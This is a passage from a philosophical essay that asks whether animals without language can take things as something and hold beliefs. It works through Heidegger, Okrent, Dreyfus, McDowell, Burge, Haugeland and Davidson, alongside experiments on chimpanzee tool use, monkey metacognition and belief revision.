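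If its powers don't make the broken thing a hammer, something else must. It can't be a biological need, because people don't need to hammer to survive. Heidegger's answer is that the practice of carpentry makes it a hammer, because in that practice *one* uses hammers for nails. He took the word "one" from everyday speech, as in "one doesn't do that". A newcomer finds these norms already in force, and other carpenters correct her when she goes wrong. The norms can't be entirely arbitrary, since nobody keeps up a tradition of carpentry that doesn't work. Within that limit, communities can invent new tools and new ways of living for the tools to serve.

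According to this argument, animals are subject only to biological norms. A lion's hunt fails if the springbok gets away. When a tiger hides a half-eaten kill under brush, it treats the brush as camouflage, and we can say it was wrong to do so if another animal finds the meat. Both mistakes are failures to get a result. A person can be wrong even when she gets the result. If she drives a nail with the side of an expensive wrench, she has misused the wrench, although the nail goes in. A chimpanzee that cracks a nut with an unusual stone has not misused the stone.

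This is a real difference, and perhaps no animal recognises a successful misuse. Young chimpanzees may pick up local techniques from their elders, but a shared habit isn't a norm unless some ways of doing the thing count as wrong. Still, the argument is less damaging to primitive interpretation than it looks. An ape only needs to take a stem as a means in order to take it as having a role in getting termites. She doesn't need to think that her community has a proper way to use stems.

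It is also not obvious that treating a hammer as broken requires a community. A castaway might sharpen a stick to spear fish, snap the point on a rock, and sharpen it again because spearing fish is still what the stick is for. The standard that the blunt stick fails to meet comes from his own purpose. Heidegger could reply that the castaway grew up among people and brought their norms to the island. That is true, but it leaves open whether an animal could also treat a damaged tool as something to mend rather than as just another stick.

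### The missing step

Even if Heidegger is right about communal norms, he still has to show that animals don't take things as anything, not even as food or as a means to an end. In Okrent's reconstruction, Heidegger's argument begins with the claim that only humans grasp beings *as beings*, that is, take things as things that exist.

Someone who has never heard of lacrosse can throw a lacrosse ball without taking it as a lacrosse ball. Likewise, a lion might catch a springbok without taking it as something that exists. To take it as existing, the lion would have to contrast the springbok's existence with the possibility that there is no such thing, and so be able to deal with what is merely possible. Okrent's granddaughter can deal with the merely possible when she wants to see the tooth fairy.

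Heidegger thought that people get this ability from their relation to their own lives. Okrent's dog can exist only as a dog, but Okrent's partner, a committed philosopher, could give up philosophy and go on existing. She knows this, if only because she is sometimes tempted to do something else. People also know that they will die. Tools and other things get their significance from the ways of living they serve, so someone who sees that her way of life might not be can see that other things might not be either. Okrent points out that the argument switches between two meanings of "not being", since giving up philosophy is very different from ceasing to exist.

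Even if we overlook the slide, the argument only gets as far as this:

- Only humans grasp beings as beings.

Heidegger's conclusion is much stronger:

- Only humans take anything as anything.

The second claim doesn't follow from the first. Taking a stem as something that exists is different from taking it as a probe, and a creature might be able to do one and not the other, just as the person who knows nothing about lacrosse can still take the ball as a ball. Heidegger needs the further premise that a creature can take a thing as this or that only if it can also take it as something that exists. Okrent, who develops a rival view based on the purposes of living things, doubts that Heidegger ever argued for this premise. Reserving the word "as" for creatures that grasp beings as beings would be a decision about words, and it wouldn't explain why so much of what animals do with their surroundings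 resembles what we do with ours.

A weaker premise is easier to defend. Perhaps a creature takes a stem as a probe only if it is sensitive to the difference between how the stem is and how it ought to be for fishing. This sensitivity involves possibilities of a sort, because the better stem doesn't exist yet, but an ape could have it without thinking that the stem, or she herself, might not have existed. Okrent also says in a footnote that the evidence that some animals can engage with possibilities and with beings as beings is much better now than in Heidegger's day. If they can, Heidegger would have to count them as *Dasein*, his term for beings like us, which he did not define by species.

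### Engelland's defence

Engelland (2015), in *Heidegger and the Human Difference*, argues that Heidegger was right to see a difference in kind between humans and other animals. He starts from Uexküll's idea that an animal's environment is only what matters to it, and cites the biologist Richard Lewontin in support. Engelland argues that the human environment includes truth. He imagines Darwin at his desk, deciding whether humans differ from animals in degree or in kind. Darwin is hungry but can put off eating until dinner, and he ought to get his answer right even though a wrong one won't endanger his life. Engelland reasons that if this openness to truth were just another biological function of *Homo sapiens*, truth itself would be relative to our species. Friedrich Nietzsche accepted something like that when he called reason an idiosyncrasy of one kind of animal. Engelland thinks the consequence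 is absurd and concludes that biology cannot explain our openness to truth.

He doesn't deny that humans evolved. He says our openness to truth requires our bodies, but our bodies don't explain it. He also borrows an analogy from linguists who write about evolution. There are intermediate forms between aquatic and flying insects, but a given species either can fly or cannot.

The step from biology to relativism is doubtful. A bee's ability to find home by the sun is clearly a biological function, but facts about where the hive is aren't true only for bees. Engelland can fairly reply that he is asking why Darwin *ought* to get things right when nothing in his life depends on it, and that survival doesn't explain this. But this reply defends the same premise Heidegger already held, and an ape might take a stem as a probe without any interest in truth for its own sake.

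Engelland separates the theoretical question of whether biology can explain openness to truth from the question of which species have it. He regards the second question as partly empirical, so his answer to it is open to revision. His evidence includes the psychologist Michael Tomasello's 2008 claim that apes gesture towards things they want but don't point just to share an interest or to inform someone. That claim is about what apes tell others, which need not match what they take a tool to be for while using it.

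Alasdair MacIntyre thought that research on dolphins and chimpanzees had refuted the difference in kind. He held that dolphins can have reasons for what they do, although only humans can evaluate their reasons and replace them with better ones, an ability children gain as they grow up. Engelland answers that being able to evaluate reasons changes the reasons themselves. In his view, an adult's reasons belong to her idea of a whole life, so "reasons" in dolphins and in people are different kinds of thing. He may well be right about adults, but a dolphin that chases fish one way rather than another because that way works better can still have a reason of the simpler kind, which is all MacIntyre's objection requires.

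Matthew Calarco accuses Heidegger of "metaphysical anthropocentrism", and John Searle complains that he never relates his account of human beings to evolution. In lectures of 1928–29, Heidegger described the newborn as living in a dim state in which it can make no definite use of the things around it. Andrew Mitchell infers that some humans fall on the animals' side of the line, or at least that being Dasein comes in degrees. Engelland replies that an infant is at an early stage of a life destined for language, not a separate kind of being.

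This reply works as a way to classify babies, but it doesn't help us work out what a child is doing today. Suppose a toddler who can't yet talk turns a spoon the right way up before dipping it in her yoghurt. If she takes the spoon as something to eat with, she does so now, so it can't depend on the sentences she will speak next year. Our evidence is how she handles the spoon, and it would be inconsistent to accept that evidence from her but reject it from an ape who turned a tool round for a similar reason.

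### Mending without words

If a carpenter's silent repair can be interpretation, we should ask whether any animal prepares, mends or improves a tool for its job. The chimpanzees at Goualougo seem to do so when they fray the ends of their stems and straighten the fibres between insertions. A sceptic could reply that perhaps the ape is captivated by her stem, as Heidegger's bee was by the honey, and chews it because chewing comes next.

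As with the bird's half-built nest, we can test this by interfering with the work. An experimenter could give the ape a stem that already has a good brush, spoil the brush halfway through the job, or give her a hole that needs a bare tip. If she chews every stem for the same length of time, whatever its state, she is behaving like the bee that drinks while the honey runs out. If she leaves the good brush alone, repairs the spoiled one and bites off the fibres when the hole needs a bare tip, it is much harder to say that she is only doing what comes next. Experiments in which apes and birds make their own tools can provide this kind of evidence.

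## Does practical understanding without a theory count as intentionality?

If an ape passed these tests, few philosophers would deny that she has a practical understanding of her probe. But philosophers would still disagree about whether her handling of the probe has intentionality, as a thought about it would.

In *Heidegger's Pragmatism Redux*, Okrent sorts philosophers into two camps. Both agree that people deal with things as this or that. One camp, in which he puts Kant, Frege, Russell and Searle, holds that this depends on judgement. Someone who sees a goldfinch as a bird, or uses a hammer as a hammer, draws on the concepts she would use in judging what each thing is. The other camp holds that acting for an end is enough for dealing with things in this way, and that nobody could judge anything without already being able to act for an end. Okrent belongs to this second camp, along with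 Dewey, Merleau-Ponty, Dennett and Noë.

The judgement-first camp argues that a person who judges that something is a hammer can have a reason for her judgement, namely that it meets the conditions for being one. She must therefore be able to use those conditions as a rule. A creature that cannot treat its own principles of sorting as principles cannot judge, so the camp concludes that it cannot take anything as anything. The camp may well be right about judging, but it assumes that judging is the only way to take something as something. Okrent's granddaughter, Betsy, seems to do it another way when she sorts her blocks.

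### A child and a coin sorter

A coin sorter sends coins to the right places whatever their date or design, much as Betsy does with her blocks, and it probably makes fewer mistakes than she does. If Betsy takes the blocks as round or square, why doesn't the machine take the coins as large or small? Okrent's comparison of Betsy with a record changer raises the same problem.

Okrent answers that Betsy has ends of her own. When a foreign coin of the right diameter drops into the tube for pound coins, the shopkeeper loses money, but nothing has gone wrong for the machine. The same movement would have been correct if the shopkeeper had wanted to sort discs by diameter alone. When Betsy pushes a cube at a round hole, however, she fails at something she is trying to do, and she may turn the block or try another hole.

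An engineer could also build a machine that tries another hole, so persistence alone doesn't make an end one's own. Okrent therefore also relies on the fact that Betsy, unlike the machine, is alive.

It is also unclear what Betsy takes the blocks as. According to Okrent, an agent is right to treat a thing as some type if she can succeed in using it as that type. Suppose a badly made toy has a round hole so wide that a small cube falls through. Betsy puts the cube through it and is delighted. If she took the cube as something that fits, she was right, but if she took it as round, she was wrong. On an ordinary toy, shape and fit go together, so we can't tell from her success there whether she is sorting the blocks by shape or by what will go through. Okrent can accept this, because he thinks that the ways in which creatures take things are practical first of all.

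### Sugar for a bacterium

A living thing survives only by using some features of its surroundings and avoiding others, and nobody assigns it this task the way a shopkeeper assigns one to a coin sorter. This is why Okrent agrees with Noë that a bacterium swimming towards sugar already takes the sugar as serviceable. Okrent uses the philosopher Kathleen Akins's word "narcissistic" for what such creatures sense, because they pick out features of things by how those features affect the creatures themselves.

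Okrent adds that an animal's needs connect the things around it. A tiger that hides its kill under brush will need food tomorrow, so other animals matter to it as competitors. The brush has a role in keeping the meat, as a probe has a role in getting termites, whereas the bacterium's sugar is simply food. If the argument from life works, it shows that all living things classify things by need, but not how many are capable of primitive interpretation.

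Suppose the bacterium swims towards a chemical that affects its receptors just as sugar does but that it can't digest. Judged by what keeps a bacterium alive, it has gone wrong, but it is harder to say what it was wrong about. It was mistaken if it took the chemical as sugar or as nourishment, but right if it took it as the sort of thing that sets off those receptors. The American philosopher John Haugeland used this difficulty to distinguish recognising from responding, in a passage that opens *Constancy Mechanisms and the Normativity of Perception* (Adams and Maher, 2017). A creature responds to whatever is there, which can be described in many ways. To recognise something, it must be dealing with one definite thing or feature, which it can then get wrong.

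Okrent can say that the bacterium's need picks out nourishment, because nourishment is what keeps it alive. That is a reasonable way to choose between the descriptions, but the bacterium behaves the same whichever we choose. Brandom's rat is in a better position, since if the bar were moved, the rat would walk either to the bar or to where the bar used to be.

### Skill and thought

The French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty argued in *Phenomenology of Perception* (1945) that the body has its own way of being directed at things, which he called *motor intentionality*. His best-known case was Schneider, a German soldier with a brain injury, who could move his hand straight to a mosquito bite but had great trouble pointing to a part of his body when asked. Merleau-Ponty concluded that a reaching hand can be directed at a place without the kind of awareness of it that pointing requires.

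The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus built an account of skill on this idea. In his account, a person who learns a skill becomes disposed to respond to what each situation calls for, rather than storing representations in her mind. Her body tends to respond in ways that bring the situation closer to what feels best. Someone looking at a large painting steps back until she can take it in, without working out the distance. An ape cracking nuts might shift her grip on the stone in the same way.

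This gives the skilled creature a standard of its own, because standing too close to the painting feels wrong and the feeling leads to a correction. But the feeling can mislead, since a tennis player's serve may feel perfect and still go into the net. The serve is bad because she was trying to get the ball over, so Dreyfus, like Okrent, needs the agent's ends to explain how skilled action can fail.

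Dreyfus and Okrent disagree about the as-structure, however. In his reply to McDowell, Dreyfus (2007) grants that a carpenter can notice a hammer as too heavy for the job. But he says that when the work is going well, she doesn't deal with the hammer's weight or its being too heavy, and that most of what people do is like this. Okrent thinks smooth hammering already has an as-structure. If Dreyfus is right, neither an ape fishing smoothly with a stem nor a carpenter hammering smoothly takes her tool as anything.

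Dreyfus said that absorbed skill has no place for mindfulness. *Applying Intelligence to the Reflexes* (Sutton, McIlwain and colleagues, 2011) quotes his remark that during such skilled activity only "attractive and repulsive forces" draw activity out of the body. Taken alone, this description makes error hard to understand, since a magnet that pulls in the wrong nail hasn't made a mistake.

Coping is also more limited than thought. In *Coping with Intentionality*, Rouse says that practical coping is directed at the actual environment, whereas we can think about things in their absence. Someone who dribbles without a basketball, he observes, is only pretending to dribble. This makes it hard to explain everything apes do with tools as skilled coping. If a chimpanzee picks a stem before she can see the termite nest, she is choosing it for a hole and termites that are not yet in front of her.

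Dreyfus mainly attacked McDowell's view that concepts shape all of human perception and action. In *Overcoming the myth of the mental*, Dreyfus (2006) argued that this view leaves out the skills that adults share with infants and animals. He later cited Chuck Knoblauch, a baseball player who lost the ability to make an easy throw to first base once he began thinking about how to do it. McDowell replied that Dreyfus had confused using concepts with standing back to reflect. Knoblauch's trouble shows that reflection can ruin a throw, but not that concepts were absent from his good throws, when he knew what he was doing and could have told anyone who asked.

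McDowell and Dreyfus both accept that the player doesn't deliberate during a good throw and that he can explain it afterwards. McDowell takes this ability as a sign that concepts were at work during the throw, while Dreyfus takes it as something the player can switch to when he stops. It is hard to think of an observation that would decide between them, and much of the disagreement seems to be about what "at work" means.

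They differ more clearly on animals. McDowell allows that a deer running from danger is responding to a reason, since danger is a reason to run. But he thinks the deer can't respond to the reason *as* a reason, by asking whether the danger is serious enough to run from. A deer that bolts from a harmless noise has run needlessly, but only a person can judge her own running by a standard and question that standard.

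Dreyfus challenged philosophers to explain how the "conceptual upper stories" of knowledge rest on a "ground floor" of coping, and McDowell declined to do so. Temple (2017), in *Answering Dreyfus's Challenge*, traces the deadlock to an assumption that both men share with Brandom, that only language users have concepts. Temple proposes that some animals have simpler concepts, which they can recombine to solve problems. Concepts could then play a part in skill, as McDowell thinks, and still grow out of abilities we share with animals, as Dreyfus thinks. Experiments are needed to find out whether any animal does recombine what it knows in this way.

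### Directedness without content

Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin take a position between the camps in *Radicalizing Enactivism* (2013). They accept that simple creatures are directed at things, but deny that this directedness has *content*. A state has content if it represents things as being a certain way, so that it can be true or accurate. The number of rings in a tree correlates with its age, but the rings don't represent the tree as being that age, so a missing ring doesn't make them inaccurate.

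The same goes for a frog that snaps at a pellet. Frogs evolved to snap because snapping caught flies, so flies are the proper target and snapping at a pellet is a mistake. According to Hutto and Myin, the frog has not represented the pellet as a fly, and creatures have states with content only once they take part in shared practices such as language. On their view, the frog can be wrong only by a biological standard, as the bacterium can.

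This position has the advantage of not requiring mental pictures or sentences in the frog, but it is less helpful with new uses of things. Evolution may determine what a frog's snap is for, but it has not had time to determine what a chimpanzee is doing when she turns her probe round and clears a hole with the plain end. Hutto and Myin can appeal to what the ape has learned during her own life, which works for a use that has succeeded before. But the first time she tries it, neither her ancestors' successes nor her own explain what she takes the plain end to be for.

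### Frogs and the size of flies

The American philosopher Tyler Burge argues in *Origins of Objectivity* (2010) that perception represents the world, accurately or inaccurately, in creatures without language or concepts. Adams and Maher explain his argument clearly before they criticise it. When someone walks round a square table, the image on her retina keeps changing, yet she sees one table with one shape. Psychologists call this *perceptual constancy*. Each image could have come from a table of a different shape, but her visual system arrives at the right shape through automatic processes. These processes are reliable because some causes are far more common than others. Tables, for example, rarely change shape as people walk past them.

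Frogs also respond to the size of an object rather than the size of its image on the retina. Scientists once thought that certain cells in a frog's retina set off feeding whenever a small dark spot moved across it. Later experiments showed that frogs usually ignore a small spot if it comes from something large and far away, and that they snap at a large spot if it comes from something small and close.

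Burge thinks this is enough for the frog to represent something about the world outside its body. The frog can also be wrong, if unusual conditions make a large thing look small and near. Burge's standard here is accuracy, which he separates from usefulness. A rabbit that bolts at every shadow is usually wrong that there is a hawk, but it may live longer because it bolts. The argument from the bacterium can't account for this difference, since survival is its only standard for what counts as a mistake.

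Adams and Maher object that Burge draws his line arbitrarily. Shivering functions to indicate that a mammal's body temperature has dropped, and a mammal can shiver when it hasn't, yet Burge counts shivering as a mere response. They see no reason why the frog's response should be different in kind just because its cause is further away. Burge could answer that the frog's response stays the same while the images vary, which separates the object from its effects on the frog. Adams and Maher reply that a sphere casts the same image from every side, and that it would be odd if we represented cubes but not spheres. This reply is hasty, because a sphere's image still changes size with distance.

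Their other, more serious objection is that the processes behind size constancy, even in good working order, get sizes wrong in predictable ways and cannot correct themselves. Adams and Maher compare a window that ought to be shut, which someone else has to shut, with a man who thinks he ought to shut his mouth and can do so himself. They argue that a system is subject to a standard of accuracy in its own right, rather than one we apply to it, only if it can change what it does when it is inaccurate.

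A frog has other abilities besides size constancy, and Adams and Maher allow that constancy may be enough for intentionality when it belongs to a larger system that can correct itself. A toad that avoids bees after being stung has changed what it does after a failure, though it may have corrected only what it eats and not what it sees. Adams and Maher suggest vervet monkeys as a better candidate. There is some evidence that adult vervets punish infants for giving alarm calls when there is no predator, though other researchers have reservations about it. If adults do this, vervets may have a social standard of accuracy that needs no language. However, an infant could also respond to punishment by calling less instead of looking more carefully.

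### Cows, deer and rooks

Haugeland himself thought intentionality required much more. *Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution* explains his view with the example of someone who takes an animal across a field for a deer, then walks closer and takes it for a cow. The two recognitions conflict only because she refuses to accept that deer turn into cows. This refusal lets her count the repeated sightings of a cow against the single sighting of a deer and conclude that she was wrong.

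Haugeland's model for this was chess. A player has to recognise the rook, but she must also be able to tell whether it is moving as a rook must, and she objects if it slides diagonally. One could train a dog to fetch the castle-shaped piece, and it might never bring the wrong one. But it wouldn't object to a diagonal move, so it would not be taking the piece as a rook. Haugeland thought that animals don't hold anything to standards in this way, and therefore have only an "ersatz" intentionality, which looks like ours from outside. When a dog brings the wrong piece, it is wrong by the trainer's standard.

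Toribio (2008), in *Normativity*, recounts that Haugeland found neither biological nor social rules sufficient to explain how anyone can tell the truth. A whole community can be wrong about the stars but not about its own way of greeting people, because whatever everyone does is the greeting. Talking to Costas Pagondiotis in *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility* (2006), Haugeland said that scientists must care whether their findings conflict with their theories, and that some of them must sometimes face having to give up a whole theory. He said the intentionality that depends on this is distinctive of human beings, "so far as we know".

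Betsy has no theory of shapes to give up, so by this standard her sorting seems no better than the dog's fetching. She may learn geometry later, but as with Engelland's infant, that ability doesn't explain what she is doing with the blocks now.

Chess may also be a misleading model for ordinary things. Haugeland held that changing the standards changes the game. But *Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution* points out that lilies didn't disappear when botanists discovered that they are not a single natural kind. People had been dealing with lilies all along while holding them to a mistaken standard. If so, the right standards can't be what made lilies the things people were dealing with. This example leaves more room for animals than chess does, since there were no rooks before there were rules for them, but it doesn't show that a creature could do without standards altogether.

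A dog might even do something like what the person in the field does. Suppose it sees a stranger's coat and hat coming up the path but catches its owner's smell. If it stops barking, comes closer and sniffs again, it behaves as though what it sees and what it smells can't both be right. Haugeland could say that the dog merely wants its owner and is still looking for him. This would be harder to say of a dog that kept checking when it had nothing to gain.

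### What depends on the word

Everyone in this dispute can agree that the bacterium needs sugar, and nobody thinks it makes judgements, so whether to call its swimming "intentional" is mostly a choice about how to use the word. Neither reserving the word for human beings nor saying that the bacterium "has a world" changes what it can do.

Other parts of the dispute are about facts. Experiments have shown that frogs respond to the size of objects, and others could show whether vervets punish false alarms or whether an ape repairs her brush depending on its condition. Dreyfus and McDowell's disagreement over whether adult skill grows out of infant skill is also substantive, though no single experiment will settle it. A good account of how a child gets from fitting blocks into holes to explaining why they fit would strongly support Dreyfus.

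If intentionality only requires being directed at something one can get right or wrong, then practical understanding can be enough. The bacterium is a doubtful case because so little in its behaviour determines what it is right or wrong about. An ape who mended a brush only when it was spoiled would be a much better case, since the standard would come from her own fishing and she would correct the fault herself. Brandom, Davidson and Sellars would still require her to recognise her own mistakes as mistakes. They think this takes language, but they need an argument for that, because the ape's lack of language doesn't prove it.

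## Do the arguments that thought needs language succeed?

The American philosopher Donald Davidson gave the most influential arguments that a creature without language cannot think, in "Thought and Talk" (1975) and "Rational Animals" (1982). He accepted that dogs can see, learn and find their way home, but denied that they have *propositional attitudes*, which are states such as believing, hoping or fearing that something is so. If he was right, a chimpanzee can push a stem into a termite nest but can't believe that there are termites inside.

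### The dog under the oak

Davidson took an example from the philosopher Norman Malcolm, who had used it to show that dogs think. A dog chases the neighbour's cat. The cat runs towards an oak, but swerves at the last moment and climbs a nearby maple. The dog doesn't see the swerve. It runs on to the oak, rears up and scratches at the trunk. Anyone watching would say that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak.

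Davidson asked what exactly the dog believes. Suppose the oak is also the oldest tree in sight. A person can believe that the cat is in the oak without believing that it is in the oldest tree. With the dog, it is hard to see what would make one description right and the other wrong. Even saying that the dog believes the cat is in a tree may credit it with too much. Davidson thought a creature can have a belief about a tree only if it has many general beliefs about trees, such as that they grow, need water and can burn. No single one of these is essential, but without many of them we would have no reason to say the belief was about a tree. Philosophers call this dependence of each belief on many others *holism*.

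The argument from holism runs:

1. A creature can have one belief only if it has many others, which settle what the first is about.
2. A creature has that many connected beliefs only if its behaviour forms a very complex pattern.
3. Only a creature with language behaves in so complex a pattern.
4. So a creature without language has no beliefs.

Davidson asserted step 3 more than he argued for it. Roskies points out in *Davidson on Believers* (2015) that the step also fits badly with Davidson's own method. Davidson held that a creature has whatever beliefs the best interpretation of its behaviour gives it. He would interpret the behaviour of a person who kept silent, and animals do many of the same things, so he needed a separate reason for treating speech as the only behaviour that counts.

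Other critics accept that beliefs come in groups but deny that a dog's group must resemble ours. A dog doesn't know that trees need water, but it may expect a cat up a tree to stay out of reach for a while and to come down by the trunk. Those expectations would give it a coarse belief, roughly that the cat is up there, which doesn't distinguish the oak from the oldest tree. John Searle, in "Animal Minds" (1994), argued that a dog's belief being hard to put into English doesn't show that the dog has no belief. Hans-Johann Glock reached a similar conclusion in a 2000 paper. He thinks that holism limits animals to simple thoughts but doesn't rule thoughts out, and that the words we use to report those thoughts have connections that the animal's own thoughts lack.

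Experiments could also narrow down what the dog believes. If a cat climbed a telegraph pole and the dog barked up it in the same way, we would know that the dog had not taken the oak as a tree. This is the method used with the ape that drops stiff stems and ignores colour. Such experiments may never tell us whether the dog thinks of the tree as the oak or as the oldest tree, but perhaps the dog doesn't distinguish the two.

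Davidson also suggested that beliefs have definite content and that only language can supply it. Roskies replies that even if beliefs and sentences both have definite content, it doesn't follow that beliefs need sentences, unless nothing else could have such content. She also doubts that all human beliefs have definite content. Even if thinking did need something like a language, it might be an internal one. The American philosopher Jerry Fodor held that thought takes place in an inner code, which a creature could have without being able to speak. Glock, in *Can Animals Judge?* (2010), rejected the idea that a belief is built from concepts the way a sentence is built from words.

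The argument from holism does show that a dog can't have some thoughts. The teaching notes *Donald Davidson* cite Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark that a dog can expect its master to beat it but can't expect him to beat it tomorrow. It is hard to imagine what a dog could do today that would show it was thinking of tomorrow. By contrast, a dog that runs to the wrong tree is doing what we would expect if it believed the cat was there.

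### The missing coin

Davidson himself put more weight on another argument, which Roskies sets out in this way:

1. A creature with any propositional attitudes has beliefs.
2. A creature with beliefs has the concept of belief.
3. A creature with the concept of belief has language.
4. So a creature with any propositional attitudes has language.

Few people object to step 1. Step 2 is stranger, since it means that the dog can't believe that the cat is in the oak unless it can also think about believing. Davidson defended step 2 with an example of surprise. Suppose he believes that there is a coin in his pocket, then empties the pocket and finds none. To be surprised, in his sense, he must notice the contrast between what he believed and what he found, so he must be aware that his earlier belief was false. He distinguished surprise from being startled, which could happen to a creature with no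 beliefs.

This seems a good account of one kind of surprise, but it is less clear why every believer must be capable of that kind. In Searle's example, a dog barks up a tree until it sees the cat run into the next garden, then runs there itself. Searle says the dog corrected its belief by seeing and smelling the cat, without needing to think about beliefs.

If Davidson insists that there was no belief to correct, he needs to say what the concept of belief involves, and Roskies argues that no answer makes both step 2 and step 3 true. On a demanding reading, having the concept means understanding that other people can have false beliefs. Psychologists test this by, for example, showing a child a puppet that leaves the room before someone moves its sweet, and asking where the puppet will look for it. Most children don't pass such tests until they are about four. Two-year-olds already say things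 like "I think the ball is under the bed", so they seem to have beliefs before they have this concept, and step 2 is false. Some psychologists argue from nonverbal tests that even infants understand false belief. If they are right, step 3 is false instead.

On a weaker reading, having the concept of belief only means understanding the difference between how things are and how one takes them to be. Roskies thinks this is what Davidson meant, and that infants show this understanding before they can talk. In 1992, the psychologist Karen Wynn showed five-month-olds a toy and put it behind a screen, then did the same with a second toy. When she lowered the screen, the infants looked longer when there was one toy than when there were two.

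This is good evidence that the infants expected two toys, but weaker evidence that they were surprised in Davidson's sense. An infant might look longer because what she sees doesn't match what she expected, without being aware that she had expected anything. Davidson can therefore keep step 3, but only by defining surprise as a more reflective state than looking times can show. That makes step 2 harder to believe, because the infant seems to have had an expectation about toys whether or not she could reflect on it.

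Davidson argued that the concept of belief requires language because a creature gets the idea of an objective world by sharing one with somebody else. Two speakers respond to the same object and to each other, and when they disagree, each can see that at least one of them must be wrong. He called this *triangulation*. It plausibly explains one way of learning that beliefs can be false, but Davidson admitted that he didn't know how to show it was the only way. Roskies adds that two creatures could respond to an object and to each other without speaking. She also suspects that the argument is circular, since I can't learn that there is a world outside me by comparing my responses with yours unless I already take you to be part of that world.

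### Being wrong and knowing it

Davidson's point about surprise also appears in a more general argument that he shares with Wilfrid Sellars and Robert Brandom. It concerns the as-structure directly, so it applies to an ape's probe as much as to a dog's beliefs:

1. A creature takes a thing as something only if it can get the thing wrong.
2. A creature can get a thing wrong, in the relevant sense, only if it can recognise its own mistakes as mistakes.
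3. Recognising a mistake as a mistake requires language.
4. So a creature without language takes nothing as anything.

Nearly everyone accepts step 1. The argument for step 2 is that otherwise the standard belongs to someone else, as when Haugeland's dog fetches the wrong chess piece.

Mark Okrent rejects step 2, which he describes in *Heidegger's Pragmatism Redux* as a demand that an agent be able to treat its own ways of taking things as ways of taking things. He replies, as he did about Betsy's blocks, that an agent's own end already provides a standard. He adds that a creature that went wrong too often would no longer count as acting for an end, so it can make mistakes only because it usually succeeds. An ape whose stem is too stiff for the tunnel is failing at her own fishing, whether or not she thinks about how she took the stem.

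Step 2 may also lead to a regress. Recognising a mistake as a mistake is already a case of taking something as something. If that too requires the ability to recognise mistakes, a creature would need another ability of the same kind before it could have the first. Davidson and Brandom can answer that these abilities come together, because someone who has learned to correct claims can also correct her own corrections. This avoids the regress, but it makes it hard to describe a child who is partway through learning them. On their view, even if she sorts her blocks well, she doesn't take anything as anything until she has all of these abilities.

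Step 3 depends on the difference between correcting an error and thinking "that was an error". *Epistemic Rationality Begins Unreflectively* (2025) gives the example of someone who remembers having tomatoes in the pantry, looks, and finds none. She changes her mind at once, without thinking about her evidence. Now suppose that, before looking, she realises she is remembering last week's shopping. She has learned that her reason for believing there were tomatoes was a bad one, but nothing new about the pantry itself. This is *higher-order evidence*, which is evidence about how good one's evidence is. If an animal responded to higher-order evidence, it would be doing more than Searle's dog, and step 3 would be in doubt.

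### Monkeys that decline a test

Psychologists have looked for something of this kind by letting animals act on their own uncertainty. *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?* describes two of the best-known experiments, both with rhesus monkeys. In Robert Hampton's experiment, a monkey saw a picture and, after a delay, had to pick it out from others. On some trials it could decline the test and take a less preferred food. The monkeys declined more often after long delays, when they remembered less well. In Nate Kornell and colleagues' experiment, a monkey saw six pictures and then had to find one of them among nine. Before learning whether it was right, it chose between two icons. One brought a large reward for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one, while the other always brought a small reward. The monkeys chose the risky icon more often when they had answered correctly.

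A monkey might do this without examining its memory. If tests after a long delay usually end without a reward, it could learn to decline whenever the delay has been long. Researchers tried to prevent such learning by holding back rewards until the end of a set of trials, so the monkey couldn't link each choice with its result. Le Pelley (2012), in *Metacognitive Monkeys or Associative Animals?*, argued that simple reinforcement learning could explain the monkeys' behaviour even when rewards were delayed.

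Other results are harder to explain in this way. *Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events* (2018) reports that monkeys declined harder questions about which of two pictures had come first, and did better on tests they chose to take than on those they had to take. Subias, Katsu and Yamada (2024), in *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, describe a monkey that still declined appropriately when researchers disrupted its memory with magnetic pulses to the brain, even though it couldn't use the length of the delay as a clue. They report a consensus that low-level associative learning can't account for everything that primates do in these tests. But the results vary by species. Capuchin monkeys rarely use the option to decline, and a test of lemurs found no sign of metacognition.

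Much of this work requires long training, but Jones and Call (2024), in *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) recognize that their guesses could be wrong*, needed very little. They put a grape under one of two cups, either in view of a chimpanzee or behind a barrier, and let the ape choose a cup. Then they offered half a grape instead. On average, the nine chimpanzees gave up their cup for the half grape on about 11% of trials when they had seen where the grape went and about 53% when they hadn't. This is sensible, since an even chance of a whole grape is worth about half a grape.

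The barrier might have reminded the apes of earlier tests they had failed. Jones and Call therefore used the barrier on every trial of a second experiment and varied the number of cups. The ten chimpanzees took the half grape on about 11% of trials with one cup and 37% with two. They had seen no grape in either case, so they must have been responding to the number of places the grape could be.

Being uncertain is still different from knowing that one is uncertain, as the psychologist Josef Perner has emphasised. The philosopher Peter Carruthers suggests that the animals may be judging risks or feeling anxious, and that an anxious monkey can decline a test without any thought about its own mind. Subias and colleagues describe a finding that complicates this explanation. Monkeys bet differently on high-contrast and low-contrast pictures, although contrast did not affect how often they were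 right. Their confidence could therefore be mistaken even when their answers were correct. But an animal can be misled by a feeling of confidence without ever having thought about feelings.

### The rattle and the stone

Chimpanzees behaved more like the person with the tomatoes in experiments at a sanctuary on Ngamba Island in Uganda. For *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs* (*Science*, 2025), Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues gave apes conflicting evidence about which of two boxes held food. In the first experiment, the weaker clue was a rattle, which the researchers made by shaking a box with a piece of wood in it, according to Projeto GAP's *Chimpanzees change their minds based on evidence, demonstrating, like us, rational thinking*. The stronger clue was a view of the food through a glass pane. Each ape received one clue and chose a box, then received the other clue, which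 favoured the other box, and chose again.

The apes tended to change their minds when the second clue was stronger than the first, and to stick with their first choice when the second clue was weaker. A conference abstract, *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* (2026), gives the number of apes as 15 and reports the same pattern in a second experiment. So the apes can't have been following whichever clue came last. But they might have had a stronger urge towards food they could see than towards food they could only hear, and followed the stronger urge.

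Another experiment, with 22 chimpanzees, is more relevant to step 3 because the new evidence didn't point to the other box. In one version, a chimpanzee chose a box that had rattled. The experimenter then took out either a stone, which could have made the noise, or a leaf, which couldn't. In another version, the chimpanzee chose a box after seeing food through blurry glass. The experimenter then revealed either a clear screen or a screen with a picture of an apple stuck to it. In both versions, the chimpanzees switched boxes more often when the object explained away the earlier clue, and a difference this large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand experiments.

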